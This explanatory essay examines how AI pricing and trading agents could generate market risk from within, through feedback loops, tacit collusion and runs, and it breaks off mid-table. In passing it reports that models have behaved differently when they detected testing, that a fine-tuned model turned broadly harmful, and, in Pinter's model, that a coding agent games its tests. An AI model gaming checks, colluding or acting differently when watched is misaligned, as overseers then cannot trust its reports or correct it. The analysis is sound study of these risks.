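# Risks that markets generate from within when AI agents buy, sell and trade

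## Risks that arise inside a market and shocks that reach it from outside

An AI agent, in the economic sense, is a software system that takes actions such as pricing, bidding or trading on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal, who doesn't approve each step. Some of these systems follow old designs, such as programs that reprice a seller's stock every hour on an online marketplace or split a pension fund's large order into many small trades. Others are new and run on the large language models that power chatbots. Owners mostly judge both kinds by the money they make or save.

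Economists, regulators and AI researchers disagree about what happens when many AI agents trade in one market. Some expect collusion, manipulation, deception and unintended crashes. Others expect competition to discipline agents that overcharge or trade badly, much as it disciplines people. Still others think the outcome depends on the market's rules and the agents' design. The dispute rests on an older distinction in economics between risks that arise inside a market and shocks that reach it from outside.

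### The bridge that shook itself

The usual starting point is *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002), which gave that name to the risk of shocks that a system generates and amplifies internally. Exogenous shocks, such as earthquakes and wars, come from outside the system.

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London, opened on 10 June 2000. Within moments it swayed so violently that some pedestrians clung to the side-rails, and it then stayed shut for more than 18 months. The engineers had allowed for the weight of the crowd but not for the small sideways push, about 25 newtons, that every walker gives the deck. Walkers push left and then right once a second, which happened to be the frequency at which the bridge wobbled.

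People on a moving bridge deck shift their stance to keep their balance, and since the same deck moves under all of them, they shift together. Their joint push moves the deck further, so everyone shifts harder. A gust of wind can start this process, which then continues long after the gust has died. Engineers presumably left it out because thousands of people walking at random cancel one another's pushes and have almost no chance of all falling into step by accident. In later tests, the engineers found a threshold. Each extra person added only a little movement up to 156 walkers, but ten more people made the wobble grow sharply.

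Danielsson and Shin argue that endogenous risk appears when individuals react to their environment and their actions also change that environment. Markets meet both conditions almost by definition, because traders respond to prices and their trades move prices. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where no bet affects where the ball lands, and endogenous risk to poker, where the result depends on the other players. A risk manager who estimates the odds from past prices treats the market like roulette. This does little harm on ordinary days, because traders hold different opinions and their orders largely offset each other. The method fails when a large part of the market holds the same position and follows the same rule for getting out.

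Expectations alone can make a market turbulent, because traders who fear turbulence take precautions that bring it about. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the risk in a market as a fixed point, the level at which the risk that traders perceive equals the risk that their actions produce.

Real crises usually mix the two kinds. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many funds were using portfolio insurance, a technique that limits losses by selling shares as their price falls. Danielsson and Shin estimate that formal portfolio insurance programs covered about $100 billion, roughly 3 percent of the market's value. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the market fell about 10 percent. The funds' models required about $12 billion of sales over those days, but the funds sold only about $4 billion. They had yet to sell the rest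 when trading opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. Outside news may well have started the decline, but the selling rules explain much of its speed.

Danielsson and Shin also claim that endogenous risk does the greatest damage. They support this with three episodes that suit the thesis well: the 1987 stock market crash, the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the dollar's sudden fall against the yen in October 1998. They explain convincingly how endogenous risk works, but their claim that it does the most damage has much less support because they don't count the crises in which an outside shock did most of the harm.

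### A fund that has to sell because it sold

The simplest version of the loop comes from borrowing. A fund's leverage is its assets divided by its own capital. Suppose a fund has assets of 100, financed by 20 of its own capital and 80 of debt. Its leverage is 5, and its risk rules require it to stay at 5.

Now the price of the fund's assets falls by 1%, for whatever reason. The assets are worth 99 and the debt is still 80, so the capital is down to 19. With 19 of capital, the fund may hold only 95 of assets. The loss of 1 therefore forces it to sell 4 of assets and use the money to repay debt.

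That sale moves the price against the seller, an effect called price impact. If it lowers the price by another 0.5%, the remaining 95 shrinks to 94.5 and the capital to 18.5, which supports only about 92.6 of assets. So the fund must sell about 1.9 more. If price impact stays proportional to the size of the sale, the next sale is about 0.9 and the one after that about 0.4. The sales keep shrinking toward zero and total about 7.5. By then the price has fallen by about 1.9%, roughly half from the original disturbance and the rest from the fund's own selling.

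The general rule for each round is:

forced sale = (leverage − 1) × percentage fall in price × assets held

A fund without debt has a leverage of 1 and never has to sell. At a leverage of 10, the same 1% fall would force a sale of 9. Whether the rounds of selling shrink or grow depends on how far each sale pushes the price down. If the first sale of 4 had pushed the price down by more than about 1.05%, the second forced sale would have been bigger than the first.

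In Danielsson and Shin's account, the events of 1998 were a large-scale example of this loop. Long-Term Capital Management had profited by betting that the prices of similar bonds would converge, and banks and other funds copied its trades with borrowed money. When the trades began to lose money, lenders issued margin calls (demands for more cash as security). The holders sold to meet them, and the selling caused more losses and more margin calls. They argue that in a market with that much debt, a moderate fall becomes very unlikely, and the price either holds or drops a long way.

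The fund in the worked example does nothing wrong by following a rule that protects itself and its lenders, but its sale lowers the price for every other holder of the same asset. A second fund with the same balance sheet, which had already made its own sale of 4, would lose almost 0.5 and have to sell another 1.9 solely because of the first fund's sale. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an action imposes on others and that the actor does not bear. Factory smoke is the textbook example. A price change is a less obvious one, because the buyer normally gains what the seller loses. The price change becomes a real problem when it tightens someone else's borrowing limit and forces a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

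Private incentives can produce endogenous risk and then fail to stop it. A fund that held back from selling would bear all the danger of doing so, while the benefit would be spread over everyone else in the market. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, add that firms have an incentive to sell. They write that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. On that day, each firm knows that the others are about to sell, and the first to sell gets the best price, so it makes sense for each to sell early and heavily.

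### Two sellers and a price that stays up

A market can also harm people without a shock or visible turbulence. Suppose two sellers offer similar goods that cost each of them 1 per unit to supply. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 10 − 2p + r units. When a seller raises its price, it loses customers, some of them to the rival.

If the rival charges r, the seller's most profitable price is (12 + r)/4. When the rival charges 4, the best reply is also 4. This is the Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. If the two sellers set prices as one firm, they would choose the monopoly price of 5.5, which maximises their joint profit. Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive.

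| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price (each seller) | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Both at the monopoly price (each seller) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| One undercuts: the seller that cuts | 4.375 | 6.75 | 22.78 |
| One undercuts: the seller that does not | 5.5 | 3.375 | 15.19 |

When the price rises from 4 to 5.5, the two sellers together earn 4.5 more in each period, and their customers lose 15.75. The difference of 11.25 is the value lost because some sales no longer take place.

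If the sellers met only once, the high price could not last, because a seller whose rival charges 5.5 does best by charging 4.375, which raises its profit from 20.25 to 22.78. Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, and each charges 5.5 for as long as the other does but goes back to 4 for good after any cut. A seller that cuts its price then gains 2.53 once and loses 2.25 (the gap between 20.25 and 18) in every later period.

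How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. The future losses are worth 2.25 × δ/(1 − δ) today, and cheating does not pay when this is at least 2.53, which means δ is at least about 0.53. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the same form, and its formula for the Nash price also gives 4 here. In that model a cheater can drop only to the Nash price, not to the best undercut, so cheating earns 22.5 and the threshold is 0.50.

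Neither number is hard to reach. A seller that changes its prices daily and values money at ordinary interest rates has a discount factor above 0.999, so sellers are usually patient enough. It is harder for them to arrive at a price of 5.5 without talking and to notice when a rival cuts its price. Sellers who manage both are engaged in tacit collusion, which means they hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement because undercutting would bring punishment. This punishment, or enforcement, is essential. Unless rivals respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable, a seller will eventually find out that it earns more by charging 4.375. Economists have run pricing experiments to test whether software can learn to punish undercutting on its own.

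Both of Danielsson and Shin's conditions hold here, as they did for the fund, because each seller reacts to the market and also shapes it. The fund's reactions turn a small price fall into a larger one, which shows up on a chart, but the sellers' expected reactions keep a price where it is, so a regulator watching for instability would see a very calm market.

### Where an agent's objective comes from

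The examples so far have assumed that a fund or a seller pursues profit. The two kinds of software agent that appear most often in research get that objective in very different ways.

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, such as the two prices charged last period, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds a running estimate of the total discounted profit from that choice. Suppose the cell for "both charged 5.5, charge 5.5 again" holds 100. The agent charges 5.5, earns 20.25, and arrives in a situation whose best cell holds 110. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate based on this experience is 20.25 + 0.95 × 110, or 124.75. The agent moves the cell's value part of the way toward that number. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises from 100 to about 102.5. The agent usually picks the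 action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries another at random so that it does not settle on one too early.

The designer sets such an agent's objective explicitly by choosing the reward, the discount factor and the list of allowed prices. The program contains no reference to collusion, competition law or even the existence of a rival, and nobody writes the strategy that emerges.

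An LLM agent uses a large language model to read a text description of its situation and reply with an action. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how the agent's objective is shaped in stages. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. The developer then trains it to favour outputs that human raters score highly or that fit a set of written principles. Some developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards they design. Finally, whoever deploys the model writes a prompt.

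Much of a pricing agent's behaviour comes from its prompt. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents only text, which told them to maximise profit over a stated time horizon and provided a record that included their own past prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula. In tests with a known right answer, the agents came within 5% of both the monopoly price and the Nash price. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-source system from early 2025 that newer models have long since surpassed, so newer models given a one-line objective would probably do at least as well.

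An agent's objective comes from its training as well as its prompt. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward that a designer specifies to an incomplete contract. A designer can no more write down what an agent should do in every case than an employer can for an employee, so nobody is sure what the agent is optimising. They point to an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to slip security holes into code, and the model also began to make suggestions such as telling a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. An agent that a firm prompts to "maximise profit" will therefore also act on tendencies left by the developer's training, both good and bad. Competing firms that license the same model may get agents with the same tendencies.

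### How far agents act in markets in late 2026

Automated pricing is the furthest along. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms. Pricing software entered the German retail petrol market in 2017, well before language models could set prices. LLM pricing is newer, with fewer examples. Keppo and colleagues cite two: Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines part of its domestic fares, and in Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. They say such deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so they used laboratory experiments.

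Publicity has focused on shopping, but the survey figures need careful reading because they measure different things. Ahead of the Black Friday weekend of 2026, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to a retail federation survey reported by Bisaha (2026) in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*. That could include asking a chatbot for gift ideas. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives more telling figures: 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Walmart's arrangement with Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is closer to the more cautious use, helping with shopping rather than handling transactions. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes it as a way for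 customers to find deals.

The sales data are consistent with the 23%. Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, and Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites, measured in visits, rose 91% from the year before. But agents acting on their own made less than 1% of purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents across the weekend, according to New York Times reporting cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000, and probably a little less if total payments have grown since then.

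Still, the growth is real. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which draws on the company's own network of online merchants, puts agent orders over the long weekend at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, though that level was tiny. Forter doesn't report agents' share of all orders, and it has an incentive to emphasize the multiple because it sells services to shops that worry about agents. Its breakdown by product is more useful. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders on the network, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Because these three products placed nine in ten agent orders, a quirk in one of them would affect many purchases at once. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

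Paying is the least settled part. Some agents check out through a commerce protocol, such as OpenAI's or Google's, which is a standard channel in which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Others fill in the forms and enter the card details on the shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. The share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November, after Muse's arrival. Forter warns merchants that agents using ordinary pages look like the automated traffic that shops' security rules are meant to block. Agents can prove who they are by signing their requests, using schemes from Visa and the internet company Cloudflare, but a shop has to be set up to recognise the signature.

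In professional trading, LLM agents with real independence are rarer still. Traders told the trade publication Risk.net in November 2026 that such agents were a long way off, citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have a stake in that answer, but other accounts from the same autumn fit it. In Lyudvig's *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026), an executive at the investment manager Acadian describes AI-driven trade execution under human oversight. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, are somewhat sceptical of banks' own claims about AI because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return. Individual investors may be moving faster than the professionals. The brokerage Robinhood has AI agents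 for them, though Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) is sceptical of their value.

Agents that would take over a trader's judgement are "a long way off", but simpler programs have placed orders for decades without a human approving each one, and they count as agents in the sense used here. They were active in the 1987 stock market crash and in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Writing in July 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann knew of no notable crisis caused by AI proper, and they used these older episodes as the closest available guide to what such a crisis would look like.

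## The view that profit-seeking agents make markets themselves a source of danger

People who hold this view think that harm can arise even when every agent does exactly what its owner rewards it for, because many agents are doing so in the same market. The fund whose earlier sales forced it to sell more is an example that involved no AI. Proponents of the view also give reasons why AI agents would make such feedback loops more severe and harder to predict.

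### Run or stay

The most precise version of the argument is a small game in the May 2025 revision of Danielsson and Uthemann's paper. After a shock hits a market, each trader, human or AI, must either run (sell its position or withdraw its funding) or stay. Running pays zero. Staying costs c to finance the position and earns b if no crisis follows. The market's resilience, θ, is the share of traders that can run before it breaks.

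Suppose that c is 4 and b is 10.

| | Market survives | Market breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 6 | −4 |

Staying is worthwhile only if a trader thinks the chance of survival is above 40%, and that chance depends on what the other traders do. Each trader who runs makes running a better choice for the rest, an effect economists call strategic complementarity.

Each trader gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ and runs if the reading falls below some cut-off. A trader whose reading is right at the cut-off can't tell how it ranks among the others, so it treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. For that trader, the chance that the share stays below θ is θ. It is indifferent between running and staying when 10 × θ = 4, so the market breaks if its resilience is below 0.4, or c/b in general.

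So a market that could survive the loss of 39% of its traders still ends in a crisis. If the readings are accurate, almost every trader runs and earns nothing, although they would all have earned 6 by staying. Each trader's choice is correct given what it expects the others to do.

Danielsson and Uthemann then change the traders in three ways to represent AI, starting with more accurate readings. If readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, 15% of traders run when resilience is 0.45 and 65% run when it is 0.35. With readings ten times as accurate, those shares become 0% and 100%. The critical level is still 0.4, so crises are no more frequent, but a run becomes all or nothing, without a few traders leaving early as a warning.

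The same change also makes the agents stabilise the market above the critical level, because the 15% who ran from a sound market now stay. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to lower day-to-day volatility by absorbing minor shocks, sometimes by buying what others sell in a panic, but to make rare extreme events worse. A long calm period would therefore be weak evidence against their view.

Firms can also end up reading the market in the same way. Many buy data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and smaller banks that can't afford to build their own AI have to buy it from a handful of suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann call this a risk monoculture, in which institutions that look different hold the same view of risk. A trader who sees a shared signal learns about the market and also about what the other traders are seeing. Once shared information is precise enough relative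 to private information, the game can have more than one stable outcome. At a resilience of 0.6, for example, it makes sense to stay if everyone else stays and to run if everyone else runs. Even a false signal can determine which of these happens, so Danielsson and Uthemann worry that a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could start a run.

The last change is speed. Humans who try to run don't always get out in time, and a failed attempt doesn't drain the market. If humans succeed with probability p, AI agents always succeed, and AI agents make up a share μ of all traders, then

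critical resilience = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

When p is one half, the critical level of resilience is 0.2 in an all-human market, 0.3 when half the traders are AI agents, and 0.4 when all of them are. A safe market with a resilience between 0.2 and 0.4 therefore becomes unsafe if AI agents replace all the human traders.

This is a neat result, but the model represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. The traders move once, and the game doesn't track time. Danielsson and Uthemann also claim that a crisis that once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours. That claim rests on their informal argument about the rush to sell first, which is plausible, but the equations add no support for it.

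A bigger tension in the paper is between its model, which assumes that AI gives more accurate readings, and its claim that AI is least reliable in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that each crisis differs from the last and that no historical dataset records how regulators and banks will react next time. They call this wrong-way risk, since firms will have learned to trust the agents on easy decisions and will then rely on them for the hard ones. But if AI reads crises badly, the assumption of accuracy fails just where the model depends on it, and they concede in a footnote that the advantage may not extend to unprecedented events. The argument then depends mostly on shared readings, because the damage would come from many agents being wrong together.

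The authorities can also change the outcome of the game. If agents expect a central bank to step in automatically once prices have fallen by a set amount, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that whether AI makes finance more or less stable depends partly on how well the authorities prepare.

### An environment that answers back

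A Q-learning agent keeps running estimates of how valuable its actions are, which work well if those values are stable. The standard proof that Q-learning eventually finds the best strategy assumes a fixed environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each result. In a market with a second learning agent, those odds change as the rival learns, partly in response to what the first agent did.

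A trading system trained on past prices has a similar problem, because those prices came from a market in which it wasn't trading. A strategy can do very well on the old data and then fail because its own orders move the price, or because other firms have found the same strategy. In terms of Danielsson and Shin's comparison, this is like training a poker player on records of roulette, where bets don't affect the outcome.

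*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case that safety work on single agents misses risks of this kind. It sorts the failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, the agents all want the same outcome but don't reach it. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense. The run-or-stay game is clearly miscoordination, since every trader would prefer that everyone stayed. The two sellers holding their price at 5.5 are colluding. These two failures need nearly opposite remedies, because better communication between agents might prevent the run but would also help the sellers keep their price up.

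Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that raise the risk. These include destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to one another, and selection pressure, in which competition favours agents with traits that nobody would have chosen. Their survey covers much more than markets, and it makes a good case that such failures are possible, but a survey of this kind can't establish how often they would happen in real markets.

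### Asymmetric understanding

Danielsson and Uthemann's agents are easy to understand because they all follow the same simple rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier considers a market in which people can't understand the agents at all.

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a dud and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a dud is, so the buyer can ask for an inspection or a warranty, or learn something from the price. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will next rise or fall, but they mean the same thing by "rise" and "fall".

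In Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond when circumstances change, but the other side's best understanding of the first is systematically wrong. He thinks AI agents could have the advantage because developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including central banks' speeches and minutes. People have nothing comparable to read about how an agent decides.

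His example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped the program win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once people worked out the logic of the move. Such an asymmetry can therefore be temporary, but in a market, money may change hands before anyone catches up.

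A trading agent may change its behaviour in response to a new rule, so a record of what it did last year can be a poor guide to what it will do under that rule. Being hard to explain isn't enough to create this problem. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and nobody explained how it works until 1971, but doctors could prescribe it safely in the meantime because its effects were stable.

The next claim in the argument is that misalignment, where an agent pursues something other than what its owner intended, becomes undetectable. Suppose a firm trains a trading system to earn high returns for the risk it takes, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds did well throughout that period, so the system may have learned only to hold long-term bonds. On the training data, this rule and the intended goal lead to the same trades. The difference shows up only when rates rise and the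 system continues to carry out the wrong strategy competently.

A manager could ask a human trader what the plan was, but an AI agent's explanation of its own trade is another model output and may not match the process that produced the trade. Testing is also less informative than it should be, because in some controlled experiments models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring or testing.

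"Undetectable" still seems too strong for the bond example. A firm could run the system on simulated data with rising rates and see what it buys, and Brunnermeier himself recommends varying the inputs to check a model's explanations. The claim is more convincing for situations nobody has thought to simulate.

An agent can also do harm while pursuing its goal exactly as stated. Brunnermeier imagines one that must maximise its return while keeping value-at-risk below a limit. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred, and it does not measure how large the loss will be on that day. The agent may find trades that lose little on 99 days and ruin the firm on the hundredth. The firm would be in danger even though the agent's risk reports were accurate and it had no intent to deceive.

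Brunnermeier expects people to stop buying when prices fall and they can't explain why. Their buying normally helps to halt a fall, so its absence makes the fall steeper. He also thinks agents could learn how a central bank reacts to trouble and take positions that leave it little choice but to provide support.

### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to split markets in two, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. He compares this to the watertight compartments in a ship. On ordinary days, finding a buyer or seller would be harder than in one big market, but people could go on trading if the AI venue failed, and they would keep the skills to do it.

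He accepts that circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit, have helped contain flash crashes. They give people time to work out what is happening. But agents can learn a halt rule like any other feature of the market, and the rule may then protect less than it appears to. Agents might sell just before the limit to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price toward the limit, or set off a halt on purpose to freeze out a rival.

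A kill switch that shut off all AI trading could make matters worse. Algorithms already provide most of the liquidity, meaning the ready buyers and sellers that let people trade without moving the price much. Switching them off would remove that liquidity, leave hedges half finished and set off margin calls. A regulator who knew this might never dare to use the switch. If there were a working venue for human traders, essential trading could move there, and the threat to shut off AI trading would be more credible.

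The weak point is that both venues would trade the same assets. If a share crashed in the AI venue, its price in the human venue would surely follow within moments, because anyone allowed into both could buy in one and sell in the other. A ban on trading in both would keep the prices apart, but it would also shrink the human venue, and a small venue offers traders little protection. Brunnermeier leaves open how to divide the market without losing too much liquidity.

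His other proposals have drawbacks, which he mostly admits. Simple, strict rules give a clever agent less to exploit than finely tuned ones, but they penalise safe and dangerous behaviour alike, and he calls this a retreat. Requiring a person to approve large trades means there is someone to blame again, but a person who can't understand a trade will approve it blindly. He would also hold firms liable for collusive outcomes even without proof of intent, and require variety in the AI designs that traders use. Most ambitiously, he proposes that nobody release an AI model to the public until the supervisor has a more capable one. Private companies build the leading models, so it's hard to see how a supervisor would obtain a better one first.

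Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative worst case and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. Danielsson and Uthemann fear agents that are too similar, while much of his concern is about agents with varied strategies that neither people nor other agents can understand. He says it isn't obvious that AI traders will coordinate more easily than humans. A rule requiring varied designs would help prevent herding, but it could make the market even harder to understand.

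### What the Bank of England has warned of

Officials have made narrower claims than the theorists. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, who speaks for the Bank of England on financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra that agents could amplify volatility in times of stress if they responded alike to the same triggers. She added in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. She also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that her most immediate concern was cyber attacks. The Next Web (2026) reported the speech as a warning of sharper and faster swings, which made her claim sound less conditional than it was.

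Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, the tools Brunnermeier distrusts. The Bank is also using simulated markets to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, returned to the subject in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thought that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond. It said this could happen even if each AI system worked as intended, which is this view's central claim. The committee also judged that agents still had only a limited role in the financial system's most important functions.

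A joint survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, indicates how limited agents' autonomy is. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, not of the money their agents control, so one very large bank among the 2% would matter a lot.

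In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, discussed how firms' AI models might threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding and closer links between key markets, such as the one for UK government bonds, as things to watch. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

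Hall's two statements are compatible, because in 2025 he was describing the present and in 2026 he was describing what agents could do. The Bank's warnings are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but they aren't evidence that it has arrived. The committee's account of current use suggests that it hasn't.

### What would have to be true

The run-or-stay game shows that harm without malfunction is possible. Whether AI agents will cause it on a large scale depends on facts about agents and markets:

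- Agents that competing firms run separately respond to the same news in much the same way. If they don't, many of their orders will cancel out.
- In a serious shock, agents sell. Agents that hold or buy would make the market safer, as they do above the critical level in Danielsson and Uthemann's game.
- Agents rewarded only for profit find collusion, manipulation or deception without anyone asking for it, and they do so in markets as noisy and crowded as real ones.
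- The harmful strategy keeps paying. If rivals or customers can make it unprofitable, the agent's own reward will steer it elsewhere.
- Supervisors can't spot the problem in testing, or can't act quickly enough once it starts.
- Firms give agents control of enough money for any of this to matter beyond the firm itself. In late 2026, few UK financial firms report agents with broad autonomy.

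## The view that competition and prices keep agents in check

Supporters of the more hopeful view of AI agents think that markets make most bad behaviour expensive, because an agent that overcharges can lose customers to a rival and one that wastes its owner's computing power gives up income. They expect agents working for buyers to make bad behaviour even more expensive.

### What buyers could gain

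A buyer has to find sellers, compare their offers, haggle, read the contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Economists call the costs of doing this, which come on top of the price, transaction costs. In 1937 Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist, arguing that a company does work in-house when buying it on the market would take too much searching and bargaining. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do many of the tasks that create transaction costs at very low marginal cost.

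AI agents that buy on customers' behalf would hurt sellers who profit from those customers' mistakes or impatience. Many people sign phone contracts that don't match their usage, and the companies earn extra from the mismatch. An agent that knew the customer's habits would pick a better contract. Advertising would probably sway it less, and it wouldn't tire of bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027 and keeps many such negotiations going at once.

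The earlier example of two sellers illustrates the effect on prices. Each sold 10 − 2p + r units, where p was its own price and r was its rival's. Suppose buyers' agents now compare every offer, so customers switch more readily and each seller sells 10 − 4p + 3r. At equal prices the sellers sell as much as before, but a seller that charges more than its rival loses more customers than before. The Nash price falls from 4 to 2.8.

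The monopoly price is still 5.5, though, so sellers gain more by colluding. Each seller earns 12.96 at the new Nash price and 20.25 at the monopoly price, a gap of 7.29 compared with 2.25 before. Undercutting a colluding rival also becomes more profitable, so the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from about 0.53 to 0.61. Patient sellers still have discount factors well above that. Buyers' agents would therefore greatly lower prices that sellers set independently but do much less to break up tacit collusion.

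The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and become less willing to switch. Sellers can also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues raise these problems themselves, along with the question of whose agent the buyer is using. An agent supplied by a shopping platform may have better data than one the buyer brings, but the platform can use that agent to steer the buyer.

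Some of the gains disappear when everyone adopts agents. A job applicant benefits from a tailored cover letter that takes little effort to produce, but if all applicants send them, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to choose well. This is an externality of the kind the pessimists describe, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

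### An agent with a second goal

Buyers gain only if their agents do what the buyers want. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines how far prices can restrain agents that also have other goals. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives his own views. It contains the most complete model of market discipline for AI agents so far, and it supports both sides of the dispute.

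The model economy has many small, identical firms. Each owns some AI capacity, A, which an AI agent splits between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. The unauthorised task earns the agent a proxy score, which looks like success but is worth nothing to the owner. In Pinter's running example, a coding agent puts effort into passing its performance tests without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but can't dictate how it uses the capacity.

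Once the agent has chosen, the owner hires workers and the firm produces. A common loss may then strike the whole economy and leave people with only a fraction ρ of their income. Its probability, q, rises with the total amount of capacity that agents divert. The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

where Π is the firm's profit and m = 1 − q + ρq is the share of profit that should survive on average. The weight ψ measures how much the agent cares about the proxy score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. An agent that diverts anything stops at the point where one more unit of capacity is worth the same in either use:

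m × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the extra proxy score from diverting that unit.

If all agents divert more from useful work, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers at the going wage. The supply of labour is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire everyone again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline.

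In his main illustration, labour has an exponent of 0.4 in the production formula and useful AI has an exponent of 0.2. If every agent halved its useful work, the wage would fall by about 13% and the profit from one more unit of useful work would rise by 74%. Even at a fixed wage, that profit would rise by 59%, because each firm would have less useful AI. The fall in wages therefore strengthens the restraint, but most of the restraint comes from ordinary diminishing returns.

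This discipline begins only after output and wages have fallen, so workers bear part of the cost. A single agent diverts too little to move the wage, so the wage limits average diversion but doesn't target the worst agents. No firm in the model loses customers or closes because its agent misbehaves.

### How a common loss weakens the restraint

The common loss reduces profit but not the proxy score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. So when agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect less profit to survive, and the proxy score becomes more attractive by comparison. If the loss reduced the proxy score equally, this feedback would vanish, although diversion would still put everyone at risk.

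With a fixed probability of loss, the model has only one equilibrium. When the probability depends on diversion, it can have several. Pinter sets q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to it. His main illustration has three equilibria:

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
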